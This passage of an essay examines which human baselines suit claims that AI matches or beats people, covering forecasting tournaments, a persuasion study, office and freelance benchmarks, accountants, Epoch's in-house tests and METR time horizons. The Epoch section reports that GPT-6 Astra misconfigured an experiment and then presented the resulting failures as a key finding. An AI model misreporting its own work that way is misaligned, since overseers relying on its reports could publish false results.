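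The *Science* experiments show a similar pattern. On the written cases, o1 led the doctors by about 50 points, but on the emergency patients it led the two doctors by only 12 and 17 points. The emergency task was presumably closer to the doctors' daily work, although the two experiments also used different doctors and different tasks.

One reply is that written cases restrict the AI too, since it can't examine the patient or ask a colleague either. A written case may even help the doctors, because somebody has already chosen the right tests and left out most irrelevant details. Takita and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse than physicians when they had to work from detailed hospital records. If that is typical, the main fault of written cases is that they leave out work that doctors do better than AI, not that they make doctors perform badly. Giving the doctors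 more time or a textbook would not fix this, so researchers would have to test the missing work.

When unfamiliarity is the problem, researchers can reduce it, as TasteVal did by paying experts for reading time. The experts wrote a short literature review and saw only a high-level summary of the task, so they could refresh their knowledge but not solve the task in advance. An expert who still loses after this preparation has much less reason to call the comparison unfair.

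Even in TasteVal, experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, though many researchers now do both with AI every day. The ban is necessary to measure how well people perform without AI, but the experts may score lower than they would with their usual tools. Comparing experts who use AI with AI alone requires a separate baseline for those experts.

The objection also has to be large enough to explain the gap. GPQA's experts would have gained 9 points on the full set if they had avoided the mistakes they later recognised. Adding 9 points to the two Diamond figures gives about 79% and 90%, both below GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. In the emergency experiment, the two doctors were 12 and 17 points behind o1, an older model. With better access to the patient and to their usual tools, they could plausibly have closed that gap, so the result is weak evidence that o1 would have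 beaten them on an actual shift.

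## When should the best people, or a team, be the standard?

A superhuman system, in the strict sense, beats the best people, so the obvious comparison is with a champion, and the classic examples are chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game chess match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996, and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by 4–1 in 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by 3–0 in 2017.

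Computer wins over chess and Go champions were convincing because players compete for years, so it was clear who the best were. A program that can beat them can almost certainly beat anyone else. Most AI tests have no champion, so the "best human" on a benchmark is usually the best of the few people the researchers recruited, and how good that person is depends heavily on how many they recruited.

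### The best score rises with the sample

Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve. If researchers test two people picked at random and keep the better score, it will be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average. This is because the better score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them, and the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations (exactly 2/√π).

For larger samples, let F(x) be the share of people who score below x. The chance that n people all score below x is F(x) to the power n, which determines the average best score. The third column of the table shows this average on a scale like that of IQ tests, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The last column gives the chance that a system better than 95% of people beats everyone in the sample.

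| People tested | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean | On an IQ-type scale | Chance that the system beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 108 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 123 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 | 0.6% |

A developer that tests two people will therefore probably find that this system beats the best human, and one that tests 100 will almost certainly find that it doesn't. (TasteVal's best-attempt baseline can rest on only two experts per task.) A fixed percentile avoids this problem. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean however many people take the test, and testing more people only makes the estimate more precise.

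The top scorer in a sample has usually been lucky as well as good. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, the best of 100 people will be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, but only about 1.25 above it on a second test. Researchers can deal with this by testing the top scorers again on new questions, or by choosing people with a long record of good results, such as titled chess players.

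### Votes and averages

A group answer can be better than anything its members could produce alone. Take a yes-or-no question that each of three people has a 70% chance of getting right. If they decide independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With eleven such people, the majority is right 92% of the time. But voting also strengthens shared mistakes. If a question misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

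Averaging numerical estimates works in much the same way. If ten people are equally good and make independent errors, their average will be closer to the truth than about eight of the ten on a typical question. Over many questions it will beat all of them. The gain is smaller when people make the same mistakes, as they may if they all read the same newspapers. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the group's average squared error is

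r + (1 − r) / n

times that of one person. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people cut the squared error by 45%, and no number of people can cut it by more than half.

A group of experts is usually a harder standard than one expert, as it was on the common scale for models and people, but it isn't always harder than the best individual. In 1999, Kasparov won a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move.

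### Professional forecasters and bots

Forecasting offers an unusually careful comparison between AI and a team of top performers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which people and AI programs, or bots, assign probabilities to future events. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters also forecast 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

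For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

The score uses logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, one team's lead over the other is

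100 × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that then occurred, a 20-point lead means that the bots gave it only 49%. A lead of 0.26 points means that they gave it 59.8%.

In summer 2026, the Pros led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. A year earlier, Metaculus had found a lead of 20 points, with a p-value of 0.00001.

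| Season | Pros' lead per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | About −6 to 7 |

The last interval is calculated from the reported p-value. It is wide enough that either team could be several points better, so the summer result doesn't establish that the two are equal. It does rule out a lead close to the size of the one in mid-2025.

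Whether the Pros beat the bots also depends on the statistic. In spring the Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of the 99. A fair coin would give either side at least that many wins less than 1% of the time, so the Pros were clearly ahead on number of wins. The average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. For most purposes the average is the better measure, since relying on a forecaster who is usually slightly better but occasionally very wrong can lead to serious mistakes.

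Individual rankings favour the Pros more than the team scores do. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat all 274 bots, even though the bots' larger numbers gave them far more chances for one to get lucky. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, partly because Metaculus adds up points over all questions, which penalises a bot for every question it doesn't answer. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged more points per question than six of the Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions.

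Averaging presumably helped the bots more than the Pros. In spring the best bot scored 4.5 points below the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below it. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points. Many of the extra bots were weak, and bots that run on the same few language models probably share some of their errors.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

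Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August a bot led the summer contest, and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

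A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though de Neufville works with Preseen and has some reason to give them more weight. The contest shows that the best bots are now among the best forecasters, but it is weaker evidence than the team comparison about whether they are better than the best people.

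The Cup's open entry also makes ranks hard to interpret. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring, in the top 3%. Among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

ForecastBench, another forecasting test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. Several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The human baseline is a group answer, the superforecasters' median forecast, so a system that equals it is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone.

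The weakness of this comparison is that its human predictions are old. The institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, and it uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Another dispute is over what the questions test. Some ask about data series, such as share prices, and the institute considers these well suited to AI. Others come from prediction markets and sites like Metaculus, and a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on these in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions can also be settled by looking up data, and that systems may just be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994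 with market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one because a system that copies the market may be as accurate as a superforecaster and still be no use on a question that has no market.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. That seems right for ForecastBench and the Cup, though the evidence that AI equals top humans is stronger than the evidence that it beats them. It is less clear how well AI does on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

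### Champion debaters and canvassers

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco, and the audience judged that Natarajan had narrowly won, according to Fortune (2019). Later research mostly used weaker opponents. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues complain in *This House Debates AI* that much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from comparisons with weak human baselines.

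*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, from ordinary adults to world champions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

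The laypeople were crowdworkers chosen to match the British population. To find the most persuasive ones, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited back about the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

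| Persuaders | People | Conversations | Opinion change, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human baseline roughly doubles, from 4.7 points to 9.7, depending on which people are chosen, but the AI beats every group. Selecting people by their results worked about as well as selecting them by professional experience, since the tournament winners did at least as well as the canvassers. The winners' 7.2 points came from new conversations after the tournament, so luck in qualifying doesn't inflate their score.

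For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made 54% more checkable factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was only 1.0 point and not statistically significant. (The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the coaching experiment alone. On the same basis, their deficit before coaching was 6.0 points.)

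To see whether any individuals beat the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person, with two estimates for each coached debater, and adjusted all 318 for luck. The highest adjusted estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Without the adjustment, three people scored significantly higher than the AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance alone if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

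A larger sample would probably not have changed this for debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders within a group differ by a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that holds for debaters, the best of 100 would average 2.51 standard deviations, or 1.8 points, above their mean of 8.3, still almost 4 points short of the AI. The tournament winners varied more, and the researchers estimate a 0.09% chance that a new winner would beat the AI. Taken literally, this means that 900 of every million people as persuasive as the winners would beat it, but a bell curve is unreliable that far beyond the data.

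The debaters did match the AI when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In one condition, the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and write about as little as the debaters did. Its lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval extending less than 2 points either way.

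The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted each group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. An AI told to write briefly may do it less well than one trained to, so the tie doesn't show that champions and AI argue equally well. But it is a reason to doubt that the AI's individual arguments are better than a champion's.

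Nobody tested a team of debaters. At their usual pace, five or six debaters writing different parts of a reply at once could have produced 294 words in the time one took to write 54. They would still have been slower than the AI, but comparing it with a team would help separate the quality of the arguments from the quantity. The rules may also have put the humans at a disadvantage, because nobody could paste in prepared text.

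In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while 18 canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. But they were not used to raising money by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more persuasive face to face.

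The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### When the best is too high a bar

The best person is the right standard when the claim is that no human can do as well as AI. It also suits the question of whether better recruitment or training could close a gap. If AI had beaten only the random laypeople, a campaign could have hoped to keep up by hiring debaters, but the results for champions make that look unlikely, at least by text.

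The canvassers and laypeople are more useful comparisons for estimating what AI would change in an ordinary campaign. Ordinary campaigns don't have world-champion debaters texting voters, so the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters understates how much a campaign might gain by replacing its usual staff. The AI should also run at full speed, because a campaign wouldn't make it wait 92 seconds.

A team is the right standard when a team would otherwise do the work. A government department that can hire ten professional forecasters will get their combined forecast, so it should want to know whether AI beats that. Most people who need a forecast don't have this option. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot slightly less accurate than the Pros is still a large improvement for someone who would otherwise guess.

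If the people can pool their answers, the AI should normally be allowed to as well. Running a model several times, or combining different models, is cheap, and many forecasting bots already do it. The spring results suggest that a single bot may lose to ten Pros partly because its forecasts aren't combined with those of other bots.

The strictest standard requires a system to beat the best person at every task, which no human could do. That is far too demanding for "human-level", though it may be a sensible definition of superintelligence.

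Losing to the best people also shows little about how a system compares with everyone else. Deep Blue was not superhuman when it lost to Kasparov in 1996, but it won one of the six games and drew two. Nearly everyone else alive would have had no chance against it.

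## Which workers should claims about jobs use?

A claim that AI can do a job should compare the AI with the worker who would otherwise do it, taking into account what that worker charges and knows about the job. That worker is seldom among the best in the profession and often isn't typical of it either. A law firm that needs a contract summarized will usually ask a junior associate, and a café owner who needs a logo may hire a freelancer, ask a relative or go without.

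Employers can only choose between the options they have. They gain from switching to AI if, after all the costs, it leaves them better off than keeping the worker would. AI can therefore be worth using even when its work is worse, if it costs enough less, while better work may not justify a higher cost. Knowledge of the job also matters. Someone who has kept a company's accounts for three years knows which supplier always invoices late and whom to ask about a missing receipt. An outsider with the same qualifications would have to find this out, as would a model.

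Simpler standards leave something out. The average worker in an occupation suits forecasts for a whole economy, but the average mixes trainees with veterans, and few employers are choosing between AI and an average worker. The experienced professional suits claims about quality, but a firm that gives the task to trainees could gain from a model well below that level. Mollick has proposed the "best available human", meaning the best person who could help at a given time and place. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, that may be a friend who once read a lease carefully, and the economic standard would use the same friend. Inside a law firm the two standards can differ, because the best available person is often a senior partner who would never spend an afternoon on the task.

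Under the economic standard, every employer has a different alternative to AI, so no published test can represent them all. Researchers have to choose a group of workers in advance, and readers then have to judge how closely that group resembles the workers a claim is about.

### Professionals with 14 years' experience

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, compares models with experienced professionals on office work from 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the professionals had at least four years' experience (14 on average) and designed tasks like those in their own jobs. In one task, the model plays a police department's firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief about buying new rifles. Expert graders rated the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than a person's, without knowing which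 was which.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors, and OpenAI's own models had gone from winning about 10% of comparisons to winning 35% in a year. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho writes that GPT-5.2 then reached parity and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

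What counts as parity in such comparisons depends on how researchers treat ties. Suppose two professionals are equally good and a share t of their comparisons end in a tie. Each wins half of the rest, so graders will judge either one at least as good as the other in this share of cases:

(1 − t) / 2 + t = (1 + t) / 2

If one comparison in five is a tie, a model that wins as often as it loses does work at least as good as the human's 60% of the time. A model whose work is at least as good only half the time would still be slightly behind.

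Ho wrote in February 2026 that the economic effects of AI remained muted, even though models had caught up with professionals on GDPval. Ho attributes this to the tasks, because benchmarks require work that is easy to specify and grade, and much real work is hard to specify and grade. The choice of professionals can't explain the muted effects. People with 14 years' experience are a harder standard than many of the workers AI might replace, so a model that matches them should be more than good enough to replace a trainee.

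Transformer makes a similar point about GDPval. The models seemed to succeed when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, and to do less well in occupations that require working out what a client really wants. The worker who normally does the job already knows most of what would go into the brief, so using a model means spending extra time explaining the task.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, as they say GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That may be a good way to track the best models, but it is a poor basis for general claims about jobs, because a great many people work in the fields it omits.

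### Freelancers and their clients

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to the economic standard because it uses real freelance projects with known prices. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the value of the 240 projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average.

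Import AI (2026) reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The second figure is for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder reports that evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If the model had failed all the ungraded projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240 projects, so evaluators presumably graded the rest later.

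One task was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different cut. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models but looked unprofessional up close. Another task was to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed.

A second freelancer who was exactly as good as the first would score below 100% on the automation rate, because evaluators would prefer the original work on some projects. The formula for ties gives that freelancer 60% if a fifth of the comparisons are ties and 75% if half are. Fable 5's rate of 15.8% therefore does not put it 84 points behind a freelancer. Nobody appears to have measured a second freelancer's score, which would be a useful addition to the index.

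Clients may also accept slightly worse work if it is much cheaper. The Center for AI Safety describes the index as measuring whether a paying client would accept the work, but the evaluators compare the work with the professional's version. A client with $50 to spend on a floor plan might accept one that the evaluators would judge worse than a $600 plan.

The prices give a rough estimate of how much a client would gain by trying the AI first and hiring the freelancer only when it fails. If the projects a model completes are worth $600 on average, like the rest, the client can expect to save $600 times the automation rate on each attempt. The center capped the models' spending at a fixed amount per project.

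| Model | Automation rate | Expected saving per attempt | Maximum AI spending per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If the models always used their full budget, a client would save nothing with Opus 4.8 and lose money with the other two, even if checking were free. Most projects finished below the limit, so the actual figures are better. The center also set the budgets to test what models can do rather than to save money, and a sensible client would give AI only the kinds of projects it tends to complete. Still, a model that completes one project in six is far from replacing these freelancers on all kinds of projects.

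Checking the work would also take effort. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was below the professional's standard. Judging a 3D model means opening it in the right program and inspecting it, which is the kind of computer use AI agents are worst at. A client who can't do this might be fooled by the bathroom picture too.

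### Twelve accountants

On narrower tasks, AI already beats people who do the work for a living. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared models with 12 licensed accountants who had an average of about five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a company's accountants settle its figures for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

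The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while the model finished each attempt in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which sells data and experts' services to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in tests like this one. But Barton is open about the study's limits, and says the team considered not publishing it because they feared people would misinterpret it.

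Barton calls the participants "junior", a slightly odd word for licensed accountants with five years' experience, but the label makes little difference to the verdict. The task writers expected junior accountants to score 30% and mid-level ones 55%, and the best individual attempts reached only about 90%, so the model would also have beaten more senior accountants unless they did far better than expected. The date when AI overtook accountants would hardly change either. OpenAI's o3 passed the participants' 37% average in spring 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, scored about 69%, above the 55% expected of mid-level accountants.

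The tasks matter much more than the people here. The designers wrote the tasks to defeat AI models and included many easily missed requirements that build on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. In an office, a colleague might catch the mistake in five minutes, but the participants had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company's files before. The study also left out talking to clients and working out what to ask them, which Barton expects to become a larger part of the job. The accountants' score of 37% and the model's 100% therefore don't measure how much of an accountant's work each can do.

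These problems affect the cost comparison less than one might expect. Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each item on the scoring list that it got right, and the accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' errors, but if they had got everything right in the same time, they would still have cost about $3.83 per item, or 18 times as much as the model. Neither ratio includes the cost of having someone check the model's work.

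### One employer's own standard

An employer can avoid having to find a representative sample by testing AI on tasks from its own workplace. Ho did this at Epoch AI in February 2026 with three tasks, and AI failed all of them. The most instructive task was writing an article from survey data that Ho had already written about. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a draft and revised it twice in response to about 40 comments. The result was readable but contained so many small errors that Ho would have preferred to start from scratch. By that standard the draft was useless, even though many people could not have written one as good.

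Epoch AI then extended the idea to the rest of its staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

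The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because only a score of 100% would let Epoch safely hand over a task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If an employee had made that mistake and a colleague had checked the numbers but not the set-up, they could easily have published something false.

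The standard is strict because it compares a model's only attempt with the level employees are supposed to reach in the end. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. But human drafts at Epoch are revised too, and Ho normally receives plenty of comments on articles. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task, which would have counted as a success for AI, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

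Epoch tested six newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. They are good enough to replace a contractor on that task, subject to cost, but not Epoch's own staff, so whether they are good enough for Epoch depends on who would otherwise do the analysis.

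Employers can act on this kind of result, and it is more useful than another comparison with professionals in general. However, it describes only one research organisation, which has demanding standards. A company that needs a passable chart for an internal meeting might have accepted many of the outputs that Epoch rejected.

### Whose hours?

Knowing a job well can make a person many times faster at it, which affects one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length is the time skilled people need, so the horizon depends on whom METR times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR compared contractors with the maintainers of its own software, who work on that code regularly. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long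 to fix the same problems.

Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours in contractors' time. If maintainers are five times faster on all tasks, its horizon in maintainers' time is 96 minutes. If they are 18 times faster, it is about 27 minutes. A headline saying that AI can do "a full day's work" would then be true for someone new to the code, but the same work would take a maintainer less than two hours.

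The choice of workers also affects forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon, though it wouldn't change the apparent speed of progress. Ho describes METR's horizons as doubling about twice a year. A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings and an 18-fold increase about 4.2, so at that rate models would reach an eight-hour horizon measured in maintainers' time 14 to 25 months after reaching one measured in contractors' time.

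If the question is whether the model or the person is more able, a contractor is a fairer comparison than a maintainer, because the model and the contractor both start without knowing the code. Maintainers could also write down some of what they know and give it to the model. But an employer isn't concerned with fairness to the model. If a maintainer would otherwise fix the problem in ten minutes, it makes no difference to the company that a contractor would have needed two hours.

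Like the contractors, the 12 accountants were working with unfamiliar files. An in-house accountant who got everything right would still have to work about 18 times as fast as they did to match the model's cost per correct item. That speedup is at the very top of METR's range for software, and nobody has shown that familiarity helps as much in accounting. So the model is probably cheaper than an in-house accountant at this kind of task, at least before adding the cost of checking. OSWorld raises the same doubt about familiarity, because its students had never used the software before.

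Outside software, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, even when the right people are timed. On the Remote Labor Index, models did not succeed less often on work that took professionals longer. They could not yet do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that takes people hours. Ho cites a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline ones. An employer therefore can't apply a horizon measured on programming to a design studio. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

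### From percentiles to an employer's decision

Suppose a model writes market reports better than 70% of junior analysts and 10% of senior ones. A developer could truthfully say that it beats most junior analysts, and a critic that it loses to nearly all senior ones. The model is above the median for all analysts only if more than two thirds of them are junior. At exactly two thirds, it beats half of all analysts (70% of two thirds plus 10% of one third).

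Employers don't hire at random, either. If a firm tried to hire only from the better half of juniors and always succeeded, the model would beat 40% of the firm's juniors. This is the same calculation as for GPT-4 and the candidates who passed the bar exam. Real selection is less accurate, so the figure would be between 40% and 70%.

The firm can't decide what to do from these percentages alone, because they don't include costs. Suppose a senior analyst costs $100 an hour and takes three hours to write a report. A junior costs $40 an hour and takes four hours, after which a senior checks the report for half an hour. One junior report in five is so poor that the senior has to write it again.

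The model's report costs $10. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's prices as $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written, so $10 would pay for reading 750,000 tokens and writing 100,000. Suppose 15% of the model's reports need rewriting, slightly fewer than the juniors'. The table shows the average cost per report when a senior needs half an hour to check the model's work and when the check takes two and a half hours.

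| | Junior | Senior | Model, quick check | Model, slow check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $160 | $300 | $10 | $10 |
| Checking | $50 | – | $50 | $250 |
| Rewriting | $60 | – | $45 | $45 |
| Total | $270 | $300 | $105 | $305 |

When its reports can be checked quickly, the model is by far the cheapest option, though 90% of seniors write better reports. It becomes the most expensive option when checking is slow, even though it writes better reports than most juniors. It costs less than a junior until checking takes about two hours and nine minutes. The model's own price hardly matters here, but it could on longer work. Kan and colleagues think it is already not worth paying for Fable 5.2 on many tasks.

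The comparison assumes that the senior needs half an hour to check a junior's report and two and a half hours to check the model's. This is fair because a senior who has worked with a junior for a year knows which mistakes to look for and can ask where a number came from. An AI's report can look finished but rest on a basic error, as GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment shows. If the junior's work also took two and a half hours to check, the junior would cost $470 per report, and the firm would do better to have the senior write it.

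The firm can't avoid this cost by checking only occasionally, because models are still inconsistent. Mercor (2026) gave models the same professional tasks four times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, got 56.3% of the tasks right in all four runs. Its average success rate on a single run could be as low as 56.3%, if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, or as high as 87%, if it had the same chance of success on every task (0.87 to the fourth power is about 0.57). So at least one run in eight went wrong, and an employer would not know in advance which.

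The example so far assumes that the senior notices every bad report. If the senior misses one in ten, 1.5% of the model's reports go out with serious errors. If each of those costs the firm $20,000 in lost business, the average cost of a report rises by $300, and the model becomes more expensive than a senior who makes no such mistakes. The junior's reports would cost even more. When errors are that costly, the experienced professional is the right comparison, because a careful firm would give the work to one.

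When checking is quick, the firm still needs seniors. They spend half an hour checking each report and another three hours on each of the 15% they rewrite, an average of 57 minutes per report. One senior can handle about three times as many reports as before. Whether the firm employs fewer seniors depends on how many more reports its clients will buy at the lower price. The juniors are in a worse position because the firm no longer needs them to write reports.

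That saving may not last. Transformer points out that new employees learn by doing routine tasks, and that junior lawyers spend years drafting memos before they argue important cases. The $270 for a junior's report also pays for part of a future senior's training, which the table doesn't count. A single firm can avoid this cost by hiring seniors trained elsewhere, but the profession as a whole still has to train them.

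Market reports are also only part of an analyst's job. Ho forecast a 50% chance that AI would do the last of the three tasks by around early 2029, but did not expect to lose the job then, because other work would replace those tasks. For example, if Claude became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, Ho thinks the staff would still have to follow the answers during the recording and ask good follow-up questions.

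## Which people should claims about science use?

In claims about AI and science, people often confuse whether a system has a human mental ability with whether it can do research. If the claim is that a system has a mental ability, such as a grasp of grammar or of what other people believe, researchers should compare it with people who ordinarily have that ability, and give both the same instructions and practice. If the claim is that it can do research, they should compare it with people who do research in the same subfield. A system can do well on one comparison and badly on the other, just as a six-year-old has a good grasp of grammar but can't design a drug trial.

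For abilities that nearly everyone has, it matters little which adults take the test. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models on 13 cognitive functions with three groups of people who had at least a secondary education. The groups' scores spanned about 9 points on average, while the models' spanned 45. The best model beat all three groups on nine of the 13 functions. How researchers run such a test can matter much more than whom they recruit.

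### Nested sentences, with and without practice

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". One clause is nested inside another, and many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting a hallmark of human language. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could match each verb to its noun. They gave each model the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "holds" or "hold" as the next word, so guessing would be right half the time.

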